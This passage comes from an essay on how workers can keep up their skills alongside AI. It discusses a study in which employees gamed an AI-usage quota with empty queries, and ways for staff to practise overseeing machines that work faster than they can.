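Practice also recovers its cost in day-to-day work only if people's skill affects that work. In Di Santi and Florida's simulation, a person working with AI never did better than the stronger of the two would have done alone, even when the person lost no skill. The pair could do better only when the simulation included a term that let human ability contribute to the joint result. An employer who pays for practice and then has people approve whatever the AI produces is unlikely to get much in return.

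### How people meet a quota

Employees can satisfy a practice requirement without learning anything. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a rule with the opposite aim, which was to make employees use AI more. A large medical-device company in China required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

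Of the employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity rose sharply towards the end of each month. The researchers, who could read every query, found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

After three months, headquarters lowered the target to 100. Branches interpreted its memo differently, so some switched at once, others later, and 15 not at all that year. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that hadn't, and estimate that the lower target cut queries by 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the reduction. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only employees whose individual performance the researchers could observe. The branches did not switch at random, but their sales had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes the result more credible.

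Other companies have also reconsidered counting AI use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a report that Meta has reduced the role of token consumption in evaluating its employees.

A minimum number of hours without AI would invite similar behaviour. People could save undemanding jobs for the end of the month, or answer routine emails by hand and record the time as practice. Compliance would also be harder to check. The company's software recorded every query to its assistant, but an employer can't see whether someone consulted a chatbot on their own phone.

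The mandate's one clear benefit was that it got more people to try the assistant. Only about 15% of employees had tried it before the mandate, and another 31% tried it in the first month. A practice quota might likewise get people started without making them practise well. Since the higher target mostly produced worthless queries, an employer would do better to start with a small requirement and check how people meet it before raising it.

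### When nobody can match the machine

Some machines work too fast for a person to take over the whole job, however well practised that person is. A system might handle 10,000 transactions in the time a person needs for one. People could still run a reduced service, so a firm could decide in advance which cases are most urgent and have people practise handling those by hand.

Staff could also watch slowed replays of the machine's decisions, pausing at important moments to say what they would do and what they expect to happen next. Like the radiotherapy team's weekly bet, this gives them practice in using their knowledge of the process, but not in taking over at full speed.

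People can also work through a sample of the machine's cases from beginning to end. They would seldom see rare faults in a purely random sample. If one case in 1,000 contains a fault, someone who examines 100 cases has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. The sample should include unusual cases, known failures and some planted errors, along with enough ordinary cases for people to learn what normal work looks like.

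Practising is harder when the machine's work is beyond any person's ability, because slowing it down doesn't make it easier to understand. Much then depends on whether people can check the result more easily than they could produce it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a computer can check, with open-ended research, which requires either a trusted agent or a lot of human effort. If checking is easy, people can concentrate on whether the machine solved the right problem. But practising a simpler version of a task that is hard to check may do harm if it makes people overconfident about judging the real one.

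People who set the goals can still write down what they want beforehand and check it against the result, because they don't need to work at the machine's level to find out that they asked for the wrong thing. An hour of these exercises each week takes 2.5% of a 40-hour week, however fast the machine becomes, and the machine can keep working in the meantime.
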